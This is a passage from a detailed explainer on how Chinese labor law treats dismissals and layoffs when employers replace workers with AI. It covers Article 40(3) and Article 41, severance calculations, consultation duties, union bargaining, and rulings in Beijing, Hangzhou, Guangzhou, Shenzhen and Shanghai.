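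Chen Shiyuan, a judge at the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court, thinks AI could amount to a material change if its takeover of a particular post in a particular industry was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control (叶, 谢 and 张, 2026, *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？法官详解*). Published rulings on AI have mostly gone against employers, but Yu Yue, a lawyer in Beijing, still regards the law as uncertain because neither Article 40(3) nor Article 41 was drafted with AI in mind.

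An employer that meets the first condition can still fail either of the other two. A contract is not impossible to perform just because the employer has removed the post from its organization chart. Chen would ask whether the post's function has disappeared permanently, and whether training or a transfer could have preserved the contract. The employer must also discuss changing the contract with the worker, so discussing only the amount of compensation does not meet the condition.

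The law does not specify how many posts the employer must offer or how good they must be. An offer at half the pay might look like a formality, and Zhang Ying says an employer should be able to prove, among other things, that it made a reasonable proposal. A worker who turns down a fair offer also takes a risk, because her refusal may count as the failed negotiation the employer needs to dismiss her.

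### Notice, the union and protected workers

For both grounds in Article 40, the employer must give the worker 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's wage instead. The employer chooses which, and if it pays, it can end the contract the same day it tells the worker.

Under the 2020 interpretation, a company that dismisses a worker without first giving its union the reasons owes compensation for unlawful termination, even if the ground was valid, unless it corrects the omission before the case reaches court. If a company has no union, Mondaq advises notifying the union at the next level up. A union's objection can also serve as evidence. In the Yantai case, the company's union had objected in writing that management had not held the required talks, and the court cited the objection when it ruled against the company.

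Article 42 bars dismissal under Articles 40 and 41 for several groups:

- workers still within the statutory period of medical treatment for an illness or an injury unrelated to work;
- women who are pregnant, on maternity leave or breastfeeding;
- workers with at least 15 years' continuous service and less than five years to go before the statutory retirement age;
- workers who have lost some or all of their ability to work through an occupational disease or an injury at work;
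- workers who may have an occupational disease and are awaiting a diagnosis, or whose job exposed them to one and who have not had a medical check before leaving.

If AI takes over the work of a pregnant payroll clerk, her employer can offer her another job or a settlement, but it cannot dismiss her on the ground that her job no longer exists. It also cannot rely on a fixed-term contract running out, because the contract continues until her protection from dismissal ends. The company may therefore owe her wages for a year or more after the AI system has made her old job unnecessary.

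### What a dismissal costs

A translator who has worked for one company for exactly six years and earned 20,000 yuan in each of the past 12 months would receive six months' wages in severance, or 120,000 yuan. If the company also pays her a month's wage in place of notice, the total is 140,000 yuan.

The State Council's *劳动合同法实施条例* (2008), which implements the law, counts bonuses and allowances toward the monthly wage used to calculate severance. If AI reduces a worker's bonuses, it can therefore reduce her severance too. Xiao Liang, a dental technician, told 周 that new digital equipment had reduced both her workload and her bonus, and that two technicians could now do work that once took five. If her clinic dismissed her after a year of smaller bonuses, it would owe her less severance than it would have before they shrank. Pay in place of notice is based only on the previous month's wage.

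The law also caps severance for high earners. If a worker's monthly wage is more than three times the local average, the calculation uses three times the average and counts no more than 12 years of service. In a city with an average of 10,000 yuan a month, someone who earned 50,000 and had worked for 15 years would get 360,000 yuan instead of 750,000. The translator's 20,000 yuan would be below that cap.

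If the termination was unlawful, she can demand her job back. If she does not want it, or the contract can no longer continue, the company owes her double severance of 240,000 yuan in place of ordinary severance. A company that has handed her work to an AI system will probably argue that there is no job to return to, even if it has just failed to convince the court that the contract was impossible to perform.

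Courts subtract what the employer has already paid. In the Yantai case, the court deducted the severance and other sums and ordered the company to pay another 78,000 yuan. A company that had already paid the translator 140,000 yuan would owe her another 120,000, or 100,000 if the court also deducted the pay in place of notice.

If the company follows the guidelines and keeps her on full pay for a three-month buffer period before ending the contract, it would pay her 60,000 yuan in wages. The buffer would also bring her service to six years and three months. For severance, a part-year of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's wage, so her severance would rise to 130,000 yuan. If the company gives the 30 days' notice during the buffer, it would pay a total of 190,000 yuan.

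| Outcome for the translator | Calculation | Cost to the company (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dismissal after 30 days' notice | 6 × 20,000 | 120,000, plus wages for the notice month |
| Lawful dismissal with pay in place of notice | 120,000 + 20,000 | 140,000 |
| Three-month buffer that includes the notice | 60,000 + 6.5 × 20,000 | 190,000 |
| Three-month buffer, then pay in place of notice | 190,000 + 20,000 | 210,000 |
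| Unlawful termination without a buffer | 2 × 120,000 | 240,000 |

These figures leave out the employer's social insurance contributions, which vary by city and would continue during the buffer. Before those contributions, the buffer costs only 50,000 yuan more than dismissing her immediately with pay in place of notice. The company also gets some work from her if she still has duties.

A buffer period helps the company legally only if it uses the time to meet the conditions of Article 40(3), by looking for other posts, offering training and negotiating changes to the contract. If it kept the worker on for three months and a court then rejected its ground for dismissal, it would owe double severance of 260,000 yuan on top of the 60,000 yuan in wages.

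### The guidelines' notice and the statutory notice

The notice in task 6 relates to the rollout of AI, while the notice in Article 40 relates to the end of a contract, which can come months later. Suppose a company plans to switch on its translation system on 1 March and end a translator's contract on 30 June. Under Article 40, the company need not give the translator written notice until 31 May, when the system has been doing her work for three months. A company that followed the evident purpose of task 6 would tell her before March, giving her time to train for another role or look for another job while still employed.

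The notice in the guidelines could also go to colleagues who keep their jobs but lose some of their duties. They get no notice under Article 40 because their contracts continue. A company can pay a month's wage instead of giving the statutory notice, but the General Office mentions no such substitute for the notice in its guidelines, and a payment on the last day would not give workers time to prepare.

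Statutory notice must be in writing and reach the worker at least 30 days before her contract ends. A worwho did not get it can take the employer to arbitration. An early announcement about a new AI system would count as statutory notice only if it met both requirements and told the worker that her contract would end.

The guidelines leave the rest of the procedure unchanged, including the grounds for dismissal, the meaning of "objective circumstances", the severance formula and the protection for pregnant or injured workers. Whether a company gave early warning does not affect whether a dismissal is lawful.

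An early warning may still matter as evidence, though it could help either side. A letter sent four months before a rollout, listing vacancies and offering training, would support the employer's claim that it had negotiated seriously. But it would also show that management had planned the change, making it harder for the employer to argue that the change was outside its control.

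## Mass layoffs and consultation with staff

A company that replaces many workers with AI at once normally has to follow Article 41 of the Labor Contract Law, on economic layoffs. Before dismissing anyone, it must explain its situation to the union or the whole staff, hear their opinions and report its plan to the human resources authorities. Other duties to consult can apply earlier, while management is still deciding whether to use AI.

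### When job cuts become an economic layoff

Article 41 applies to cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the staff, so very few dismissals can trigger it in a small company. *裁减2人也要报告政府合适吗?*, from the law firm Guantao, describes a Shanghai company that cut two of its 11 employees. The court treated this as an economic layoff and found it lawful because the company had presented its plan to a staff meeting and reported it. Guantao considers it unreasonable that a company of ten would have to follow the same procedure to dismiss one person.

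The law does not say over what period to count dismissals toward the 20-person threshold, so an employer that dismisses 15 people in March and another 15 in June might argue that it never reached 20. Workers who agree to leave do so under Article 36, which is separate from the layoff procedure in Article 41. In December 2014 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published draft rules for public comment, *企业裁减人员规定*, that would have required a company with a ground for layoffs to notify its union or staff, and the authorities, 30 days before 20 or more people left by agreement. Article 41 contains no such requirement, so an employer that persuades enough people to leave by agreement can usually avoid the layoff procedure.

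### The explanation, the opinions and the report

The employer must give its explanation 30 days in advance and, unlike under Article 40, cannot pay a month's wage instead. It can tell either the union or all staff, so the online retailer in the earlier example could inform the union and leave its 200 customer service workers to hear the news from the union. Task 6 of the guidelines is better for workers because it encourages companies to inform the affected workers directly. Like the notice under Article 40, the explanation may come long after the AI system has gone live.

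Article 41 also does not specify what the explanation must contain. The ministry's draft would have required the company to give its ground for the layoffs, with evidence, list the departments and posts affected, and describe what it had already done to avoid the layoffs. A preliminary plan would then have set out the number of people to be laid off, the selection criteria, the timetable and the compensation. A company that wants to follow task 6 could use this list as a model for its own notice.

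After hearing opinions, the employer reports its plan to the human resources authorities, but it does not need their approval or the union's. According to *六省市经济性裁员案调研报告*, a survey of court cases by Guantao partner Hu Yanlai, officials who reject a plan are in effect exercising a power of approval and risk being sued, but accepting every plan would make layoffs easy. Some officials avoid the problem by not issuing a receipt.

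In 2021, the human resources bureau of Pingdingshan, a city in Henan Province, set up a joint review procedure in its notice *关于建立企业经济性裁员指导处置机制的通知*. Labor inspectors, unemployment insurance officials, the union and the department that supervises the company check whether a planned layoff fits one of the statutory grounds.

An employer that skips the report runs a large risk that a court will find the dismissal unlawful. Hu examined 175 first-instance judgments from 2014 to 2017 in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Courts found the dismissal unlawful in 61 cases, 27 of them because the employer had not reported its plan. Most courts also ruled against employers that had failed to explain the situation or hear opinions. However, Hu found rulings in Beijing that such a procedural fault did not make the layoff unlawful.

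### Who stays, and who can come back

When choosing whom to lay off, the employer must give priority to keeping three groups:

- workers with relatively long fixed-term contracts;
- workers with open-ended contracts;
- workers whose household has no other earner and who support an elderly person or a child.

If the retailer keeps 40 people to handle complaints that the AI cannot resolve, it may want those who work best with the new system, including some who joined last year on one-year contracts. But the law gives priority to colleagues with open-ended contracts, who have often been there longest. If the retailer keeps nobody in the department, that priority helps them only if it extends to jobs elsewhere in the company, which Article 41 does not settle.

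Workers dismissed in a mass layoff receive ordinary severance. If the company hires again within six months, it must notify them and prefer them to other applicants "under equal conditions" (同等条件). A retailer that advertised for AI trainers four months after laying off customer service staff would have to notify them, but could still choose an outsider with better qualifications. These duties cover only the company's own hiring, so they would probably not apply if the retailer outsourced the remaining work to a call center.

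### AI as "major technological innovation"

An employer needs one of four grounds for an economic layoff:

1. It is reorganizing under the bankruptcy law.
2. It is in serious difficulties in its production or operations.
3. It has switched to other products, introduced a major technological innovation or changed the way it does business, and still needs to cut staff after changing labor contracts.
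4. Another major change in the objective economic circumstances on which the contracts were based has made them impossible to perform.

Only the third ground, technological innovation, is likely to suit a profitable company that adopts AI to save money, because it has no financial test. Local standards for "serious difficulties" can be very strict. Hu's companion article *奄奄一息才可裁员自救,死了还要爱吗?* cites a 2001 rule in Tianjin that required three years of growing losses, two years of running below 60 percent of capacity with at least half the staff idle, and six months of wages below the local minimum.

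The argument for including AI starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, since a company's technology has changed in a major way if software takes over the work of a whole department. Shen Jianfeng's argument for keeping AI out of Article 40 depends on this reading. The rest of the third ground supports it, because switching products and changing business methods are also management decisions. Choosing to adopt AI therefore does not by itself prevent a company from using this ground.

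*AI出现了“我”就要被失业？* (2026), an explainer from the union news site 中工网, makes the common objection that AI is a business choice within the company's control and therefore not a statutory reason for layoffs. That reasoning works well against Article 40(3), where many courts require the change to come from outside the company, but badly against a ground for mass layoffs that consists of things companies choose to do.

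A better objection is that the law requires the innovation to be "major" but does not define the term. Almost any company can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon. If that were enough, an employer could create grounds for mass dismissal whenever software became cheaper than staff. A court could reasonably consider how much the technology had changed the company's operations, as well as how many people the company wanted to cut. The retailer would then have a fair argument if the AI actually handled most inquiries, but a poor one if it had bought the system mainly to justify the cuts.

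The employer must also have tried changing contracts before laying anyone off. The retailer would have to look for other work for its 200 agents and agree new contracts with those who accept it. If 60 accepted, it could lay off the other 140 only if the layoffs were still necessary. The law does not say how many offers the retailer must make. In the Yantai case, which concerned a single cashier, the court found that company resolutions showed how management had reached its decision but not that the new finance system had made the job unnecessary. If the retailer relied on Article 41, it could likewise have to prove that each of the 140 jobs had become unnecessary.

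An employer that has justified mass layoffs by arguing that its AI system is a major technological innovation would also struggle to call the same system a material change under Article 40(3) if it later dismissed a few more people individually. Judges such as Chen Shiyuan keep the grounds for mass layoffs separate from those in Article 40(3).

Employers have rarely used the ground. In Hu's survey, 85 of the 175 cases rested on a statutory ground for layoffs:

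| Ground | Cases |
|---|---|
| Serious difficulties | 60 |
| Bankruptcy reorganization | 7 |
| Change in business methods | 7 |
| Other objective economic circumstances | 5 |
| Switch to other products | 3 |
| Major technological innovation | 3 |

Those judgments date from before generative AI, and the survey could not include layoffs that ended in a settlement. But Yu Yue, the Beijing lawyer, said in June 2026 that there were still few cases. She attributed this to an unclear standard, a demanding procedure and high costs.

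The burden of a mass layoff comes from the time the procedure takes and the damage a mistake can do, since severance follows the same formula as under Article 40. If the 140 agents had each earned 8,000 yuan a month for five years, lawful layoffs would cost 5.6 million yuan in severance. Failing to file a required report could double that. Mass layoffs also attract attention, and Hu warns that they can set off collective protests. He mentions one dispute involving 145 workers.

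Negotiated exits avoid most of these problems. Yu says that since early 2025 she has seen companies tell staff that AI has reduced the need for people and then try to agree on departures. She says disputes follow when the talks fail. But workers negotiate individually, and the employer does not have to explain the whole plan to the union or the authorities.

### Consultation before anyone loses a job

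Two binding rules can require a company to consult its staff before it decides on any dismissals. Article 4 of the Labor Contract Law covers company rules and "major matters" that directly affect workers' vital interests. Its list of subjects includes pay, working time, rest, safety, insurance and benefits, training, discipline and work quotas, and ends with "etc." (等). The employer must discuss its proposals with the workers' congress (a body of elected staff representatives) or with all staff. It must then settle them through "equal consultation" with the union or workers' representatives, and publish the result or inform the workers.

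The list covers many effects of using AI, though not the decision to use it. If the retailer raises the number of inquiries each agent must handle because AI now drafts the replies, it is changing a work quota. If it ties bonuses to scores that the software calculates, it is changing pay. A program to retrain agents as AI trainers falls under training. The retailer has to consult on each of these even if nobody loses a job.

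It is less certain that the employer must also consult staff on the rollout itself. A system that will replace 200 people plainly affects their vital interests, and the "etc." in Article 4's list could include it. But every item named in the list concerns working conditions, while the choice of technology is usually a matter for management. The law also deals with dismissals separately, in Articles 40 to 43. The safer conclusion is that Article 4 covers the changes AI makes to people's work, and may cover the rollout when management already knows it will eliminate a large number of jobs.

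Article 4 has limited force. It does not specify what happens if the two sides cannot agree, and employers commonly treat the final decision as theirs. Under Article 80, the authorities can order corrections and issue a warning when company rules break the law, but that article does not mention "major matters". Employers face a greater risk in court. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation, judges can rely on a company rule if it is lawful and the employer adopted it through the required consultation and published it. If a retailer disciplined agents under an AI monitoring rule it had never discussed with them, a court might ignore the rule.

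The other duty comes from the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024. Article 17 requires a company to hear the opinions of its union, and of staff through the workers' congress or in other ways, when it considers restructuring, dissolution, bankruptcy, "major questions" of business operations or important company rules. Replacing a department with AI is probably a major question, but giving staff a writing assistant probably isn't.

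The duty in Article 17 is the earliest of these because it applies while the company is still studying the decision. It is also weak, because the company must listen to staff but need not reach agreement with them or explain why it rejects their views, and the law sets no specific penalty for skipping this step. Companies with at least 300 employees must also have an employee representative on the board of directors, unless they have one on a supervisory board. That representative may hear about an AI project well before the rest of the staff.

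| Source | When it applies | What the employer does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Law, Article 17 | While considering a major business question | Hears the union and staff | Yes, with no specific penalty |
| Labor Contract Law, Article 4 | When deciding rules or major matters that affect workers | Discusses with staff, consults the union or representatives, announces the result | Yes |
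| Guidelines, task 6 | During a large-scale AI rollout | Tells affected workers in advance | No |
| Labor Contract Law, Article 41 | 30 days before an economic layoff | Explains to the union or all staff, hears opinions, reports the plan | Yes |

### Collective bargaining and the union federation

A collective contract could make the voluntary request in task 6 binding on a company. Under the Labor Contract Law, the union and the employer can negotiate a contract on pay, working time, benefits and similar matters. The workers' congress or all staff must approve the contract, and it takes effect if the labor authorities raise no objection within 15 days of receiving it. The retailer's union could, for example, negotiate three months' notice of any AI rollout, six months on full pay and first choice of vacancies. If the company broke these promises, the union could take the dispute to arbitration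 and then to court.

Task 13 may encourage such agreements. In a passage about people working alongside machines, the General Office calls for better mechanisms for "consultation and coordination" (协商协调机制) on workers' rights. The passage does not specify who should consult whom, or whether consultation covers the decision to adopt AI. Local governments could add AI to the usual topics of collective bargaining, or discuss it in the existing three-way meetings of labor officials, unions and employers. They could also help when talks break down. In July 2026 Shanghai's human resources bureau required district officials to take up a dispute over a collective contract when either side asks them to (*上海市集体协商争议协调处理办法*).

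Much depends on what the All-China Federation of Trade Unions chooses to negotiate. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026), the federation's newspaper, the Workers' Daily, called in June 2026 for stronger oversight of AI algorithms, with a greater say for unions and workers' representatives. The unions' five-year plan, released in August, is more specific but concerns gig workers. According to China Daily's *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections* (2026), the unions want to recruit at least 7.5 million of them and push platform companies into collective bargaining over pay, algorithms and working conditions.

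Xinhua reported that by 10 November, 18 large platforms had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms as part of this campaign, covering more than 25 million workers in freight, ride-hailing, delivery and courier services. The delivery platforms Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale stopped fining riders for late orders. Huolala, a freight platform, promised to lower its overall commission to about 9 percent, and the ride-hailing company T3 wrote the local minimum hourly wage into its agreement.

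The agreements show that Chinese unions can bargain collectively over software, but the agreements cover how platforms pay and treat people whose work they still need. A union bargaining over AI replacement would be asking an employer to delay savings or keep posts it no longer wanted, which is harder to win. The federation does not appear to have made that demand publicly. On 2 December it appointed 49 people, including lawyers, academics and platform workers, to an expert committee on algorithm bargaining. The committee's four industry groups, listed by China National Radio in *全国总工会成立平台劳动规则和算法协商专家委员会* (2026), cover the same four platform sectors but not the offices and factories where employees may lose their jobs to AI.

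## How arbitrators and courts have ruled on replacement by AI

A worker whose union has not bargained over AI can still challenge a dismissal individually. Between December 2025 and November 2026, courts, officials and state media publicized four such claims that workers won, in Beijing, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The main issue in each was whether the employer could rely on Article 40(3) of the Labor Contract Law, which permits dismissal after a material change in objective circumstances. A Shanghai court sided with an employer on the same ground in an older case about ordinary business software.

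### Beijing: the map data collector

Liu joined a technology company on 1 July 2009 and collected map data by hand. In early 2024 the company decided to switch to AI-led automated collection. It closed its navigation products department, eliminating Liu's post, and dismissed him on 26 December 2024. According to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision* (2026), the company cited a material change in objective circumstances and a failure to agree on new contract terms.

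Liu went to arbitration and won. The arbitrators applied Article 79 of the joint answers on labor disputes that Beijing's High People's Court and arbitration commission issued in April 2024, seven years after their earlier guidance. Article 79 defines a material change in much the same terms. According to Huanqiu, the arbitrators observed that the typical examples of such a change, such as natural disasters, all lie outside a company's ordinary decisions and risk control. They considered adopting AI to stay competitive an ordinary decision, and found that by dismissing Liu over it, the company had shifted a normal risk of technological change onto him.

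The company sued and lost in two courts. It argued on appeal that technology and the market had changed, and the court replied that any business should expect such changes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the company could not prove it had talked to Liu about changing his contract.

The company had to pay double severance. Liu had worked there for 15 years and just under six months, so severance under the statutory formula would be 15.5 months' wages, or 31 months' when doubled, unless the cap for high earners applied. Beijing's human resources bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year.

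### Hangzhou: the man who checked an AI model's answers

Zhou joined a financial technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked the answers large language models (the systems behind chatbots) gave users, and filtered out illegal content and privacy breaches. In early 2025 the company proposed moving him to a lower-level operations job at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company ended his contract.

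At first the company cited restructuring and a reduced need for staff. Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI could do his checking, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. In *AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘*, a commentary on the business site Huxiu, 斯凯 (2026) writes that the company also argued that AI was cheaper.

The arbitrators ruled for Zhou. The company sued in August 2025 and lost in the Yuhang district court, then in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the appeal court said a material change typically means an event such as a relocation or merger, and that the company's reasons did not qualify. The court also found that the company had failed to show the contract was impossible to perform, and that its offer of a job with a 40 percent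 pay cut was not reasonable.

The judge, Shi Guoqiang, said the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, not because of objective factors such as business cuts, poor management or a need to reduce losses. These examples fit poorly with the Ministry of Labor's 1994 explanation, which leaves serious business difficulties to the rules on economic layoffs. Taken literally, Shi's remark would let a loss-making company use Article 40(3) instead. He may have meant only that Zhou's employer was not in trouble.

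Zhou's award of more than 260,000 yuan exceeds what the usual formula would give. For between two and three years' service at 25,000 yuan a month, double severance would be 125,000 or 150,000 yuan. Sixth Tone mentions "related losses" as well as compensation for the dismissal, which may explain some of the difference. The company had offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, and EHangzhou describes the arbitration award as additional compensation, so the 260,000 yuan may have come on top of that offer.

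### Guangzhou: the graphic designer

Wei had worked for a technology company in Guangzhou for more than three years when it brought in an AI drawing system and reorganized. It abolished the post of graphic designer and created posts for "full-project designers" (全案设计师), who handle complex creative work from start to finish. After Wei and the company failed to agree on compensation for leaving, it dismissed him under Article 40(3), paying about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of notice.

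Li Guijie (2026) reported for China Youth Daily, in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*, that the arbitrators found Wei's dismissal lawful and rejected his claim. The Nansha District People's Court disagreed and ordered the company to pay about 35,000 yuan more, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment.

A report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public as *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, gives the same surname, judge and sums for this case. Sixth Tone mentions a 2024 Guangzhou ruling in favor of a designer replaced by the image tools Midjourney and Pixso AI. That ruling may be from an earlier stage of Wei's dispute or from a separate case.

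The appeal judge, Chen Shiyuan, helped to write the account of the case in Southern Metropolis Daily (Zhao Qing, 2026, *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌*). The company told the court that it had orally offered Wei a post as a full-project designer, but it had no evidence of this. Wei said he would have accepted. The court did not accept the company's claim as proof of negotiation, but did treat it as a sign that the company still needed designers. The company also had not shown that Wei was still unable to do the work after it had trained him, or that the two sides had looked for another suitable post and found none.

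To meet the negotiation requirement, employers must propose another job, but proposing one that uses the same skills suggests that the contract could have continued. Presumably this is no longer a problem if the worker turns down a fair offer, because the employer has then made the reasonable effort that Chen looks for. Wei's employer could not prove it had made any offer.

### Shenzhen and Shanghai

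The Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen decided the cashier's case that the Yantai news site 水母网 reported. Beijing Daily's *以岗位被AI取代为由裁员，是否合法？* (2026), which reprints an article from the courts' own newspaper, names the court and gives more of the facts.

The cashier, Kang, had worked for the company since August 2015 and had an open-ended contract. In September 2024 the company told Kang that its new finance system made the post unnecessary and that Kang was unsuited to any vacancy. Kang objected that the company had decided this without trying a transfer or training. An assessment form showed that managers had made up their minds before the talks began, and in the talks the company said it would not pursue a transfer. The court concluded that the two sides had discussed ending the contract, which does not count as discussing changes to it.

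The court also found that other finance staff were still working, so the department had not been dissolved. Because the court ruled on the company's evidence, it did not decide whether a finance system could ever count as a material change. The firmer view that automation cannot qualify, because it is an internal business choice, appears in the commentary printed after the case.

In the Shanghai case, Gui had been a data analyst at a retail company since June 2004. In 2016 the company rolled out an ERP system to its stores nationwide. The software, which links functions such as sales, stock and accounts, greatly reduced the manual work on statistics, and the company abolished Gui's post in January 2017. It offered him a store management job several times, by email and in person, with training and the same rank and pay. Gui refused, arguing that his old post still existed. The company dismissed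 him on 16 May 2017 with severance and a month's pay in place of notice.

The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court held that the system had reduced the company's need for the work and that this was a material change. Since the company had negotiated in good faith and made a reasonable offer, the dismissal was lawful. The technology was ordinary business software, although the law firm alliance L&E Global titled its summary *Shanghai Court Upholds Legitimate Termination After AI-Driven Job Change* (2026).

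Gui's employer, a retailer, treated him far better than the other four employers treated their workers, but that does not fully explain the result. The retailer chose its software as freely as Liu's employer chose AI, and the Beijing courts would probably have rejected its case at the first step. L&E Global describes Shanghai's approach as slightly more lenient than other regions'.

### Choice, foresight and control

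The Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou decisions all reason that a material change in circumstances has to come from outside the company. Adopting AI does not qualify, because the company chooses whether to do it, can anticipate that technology will change, and controls how it reorganizes. If it did qualify, the company would keep the savings from new technology while the worker bore the cost.

Whether an employer could have foreseen replacement by AI depends on how specific the foresight must be. When Liu joined in 2009, his employer could hardly have predicted that AI would collect its map data 15 years later. But the appeal court asked only whether a company should expect technology and markets to change, and the answer is always yes. Under this test, an employer gains little by showing that it signed the contract long before modern AI existed.

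Companies also vary in how much control they have over whether to automate. The Beijing arbitrators treated automating to keep up with competitors as a voluntary decision, although a small mapping company may feel it has no real choice once its competitors have automated. The arbitrators' view is strict, but a looser one would let nearly any company in a competitive industry claim that the market had forced it to cut staff.

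Zhou's employer based its argument on cost. Beijing's Article 79 mentions excessive cost, but that refers to the cost of performing the contract, and Zhou's wage had not gone up. The company had found a cheaper way to get the work done, which is different from being unable to afford him.

The Hangzhou court's comparison with relocations and mergers is weaker, because companies often choose those too. Beijing's definition avoids this problem by using the example of a relocation caused by a change in law or policy.

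All four losing employers had also not negotiated properly, or could not prove that they had. So it is hard to tell whether an employer that adopted AI and then behaved as Gui's employer did would win. It would probably lose in Beijing, because the courts there rejected AI adoption as a ground in itself.

### What the employers did wrong

Arbitrators and courts faulted employers on two conditions in Article 40(3), impossibility of performance and negotiation. Several of these faults resemble practices that companies should avoid under task 6 of the guidelines.

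| Fault | Case | Condition not met | Closest request in task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company still needed the work or the skills | Guangzhou, Shenzhen | Impossible to perform | None |
| No proof of training | Guangzhou | Impossible to perform | Support for moving to other work, if this includes training |
| Transfer with a 40 percent pay cut | Hangzhou | Negotiation | Support for moving to other work, with no standard for pay |
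| Talks only about leaving | Guangzhou, Shenzhen | Negotiation | Support for moving to other work |
| No proof of talks on changing the contract | Beijing | Negotiation | Support for moving to other work |

Article 40(3) does not mention training, but Chen included it in her test of whether the contract could have continued. She advises employers to negotiate, and to try training or an internal move before dismissing anyone. State broadcaster CCTV drew much the same advice from the Hangzhou ruling. Both appeared months before the guidelines, so judges were already looking for such efforts when the General Office encouraged companies to help people move to other work.

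In November, the Shenzhen judge similarly recommended consultation, transfer and training. Experts quoted in Workers' Daily's *'AI Employees' Are More Useful* recommend the same steps in the same order.

The rulings also give some idea of what a reasonable transfer is, which the guidelines do not. A different kind of job at the same rank and pay was enough in Shanghai, while a 40 percent pay cut was too much in Hangzhou. A cut of 10 or 15 percent would fall between the two, and a court might consider how similar the work was and whether the company had a better job to offer.

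The match is much weaker for advance notice. In the published reasoning for the four cases, no arbitrator or court faulted the employer for failing to warn the worker before introducing the technology. Liu's employer decided on the switch in early 2024 and did not dismiss him until late December, but the delay did not help it in court.

Gui's employer, a retailer, came closest to what task 6 describes, nine years before the guidelines. It offered him another job and training during the four months or so between the decision to abolish his post and his dismissal. That resembles a buffer period, although the employer was trying to meet the compulsory conditions of Article 40(3).

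Chen advises workers to save evidence of the reorganization, the abolition of their post and the negotiations. Employers need such evidence even more, since Wei's employer lost partly because it could not prove that a conversation had taken place.

### Whether AI can ever be a material change

Chen says this "cannot be generalized" (不能一概而论), and her test allows for exceptions. Suppose a translation agency's clients all stop paying for human translation within a few months. The agency could argue to a court in Guangzhou that its customers had made the change and it had not chosen it. In Beijing, the ruling in Liu's case would count against that argument, because the appeal court treated market changes as a risk that companies should foresee.

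The commentary on the Shenzhen case leaves employers much less room because it treats replacing people with an automated system as an inherently foreseeable and controllable decision. Shen Jianfeng, the law professor who would apply the rules on economic layoffs to AI cases, reaches a similar result through different reasoning.

Other lawyers think the answer depends on the facts. Hong Guibin, a senior partner at a Shanghai law firm, told Li Guijie that a court should look at the company's business, the state of the market, what the worker used to do and what the company did to find other work for them. He thinks the employer should have to show that the worker's old tasks had to disappear and did so as a whole. Hong sees the disputes as a matter of applying existing law to new technology, not as a gap in the law.

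Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, does see a gap. Yin argues that replacement by AI is a turnover of labor caused by industrial upgrading, unlike the external events the rule was meant for. Yin wants legislators to adapt the law, and proposes a statutory duty on companies that automate to find places for displaced workers, and more detailed rules on compensation. Yin also doubts that negotiating over a different post is the best solution, because workers mainly need new skills. Regular training inside companies could prevent some of the disputes.

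Jiang Xiaotong, the lawyer who represented Zhou, expects courts to examine whether there was a legally significant change, whether the negotiations were fair and avoided large pay cuts or demotions, and whether the company met its obligations on training and reassignment. Zhang Ying derives a similar but stricter list from the Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou decisions. She would require employers to prove that the post is permanently gone and that they have exhausted training and transfers. Article 40(3) does not expressly require an employer to exhaust every alternative, and the Shanghai court found one reasonable offer, repeated several times, to be enough.

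Zhang also points to a weakness in asking whether a post has disappeared. If AI allows three people to do the work of ten, seven may lose their jobs while the post survives. She fears that courts will struggle to find any one of those dismissals unlawful. The Shenzhen ruling suggests that workers fare better when the employer relies on Article 40(3), because the court held it against the company that colleagues were still working in Kang's department.

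### "China has banned AI layoffs"

Reports often made these decisions sound like a general prohibition. After the Beijing case, Zhang (2025) reported for Yicai, in *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal*, that dismissing people because AI had replaced their roles was unlawful. Headlines about the Hangzhou ruling included Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026). On social media, this became a claim that China had banned companies from laying off workers because of AI. The technology site Ubergizmo (2026) quoted and corrected that claim.

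The Hangzhou court stated that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss workers or cut their pay because of technological progress, according to Swezey (2026) in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*. An employer and a worker can still agree on a lower wage or an exit. Writing about the Beijing case, Taylor Wessing points employers to agreed terminations under Article 36 and economic layoffs under Article 41.

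The decisions restrict how a company may use Article 40(3), but they do not stop it from adopting AI or reducing its staff. Chen says the courts fully recognize companies' right to innovate and go digital. The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case in a collection about protecting the rights of both AI companies and workers.

Chinese law has no general doctrine of binding precedent, so some reports also overstate the legal force of the decisions. Caixin, for example, calls the Hangzhou ruling a significant precedent. The Supreme People's Court selects a small number of "guiding cases", which lower courts are supposed to refer to in similar disputes. Courts, arbitration commissions and government departments also publish "typical cases" to explain the law and influence how people behave. These rank below guiding cases, and a judge in another province may decide differently.

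Typical cases can still influence local courts. Appeals from Hangzhou's district courts go to the court that ruled for Zhou, so district judges there have a practical reason to follow its reasoning. In Beijing, Article 79 probably matters more than Liu's case, because the accompanying notice directs the city's courts and arbitration commissions to apply the article.

Published cases are also a poor guide to how often workers win. Officials choose them for the message they send, and settled disputes produce no ruling to publish. Decision-makers can reach different conclusions from the same facts. Arbitrators rejected Wei's claim, and a worker who gave up at that stage would have received nothing more.

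### The Supreme People's Court

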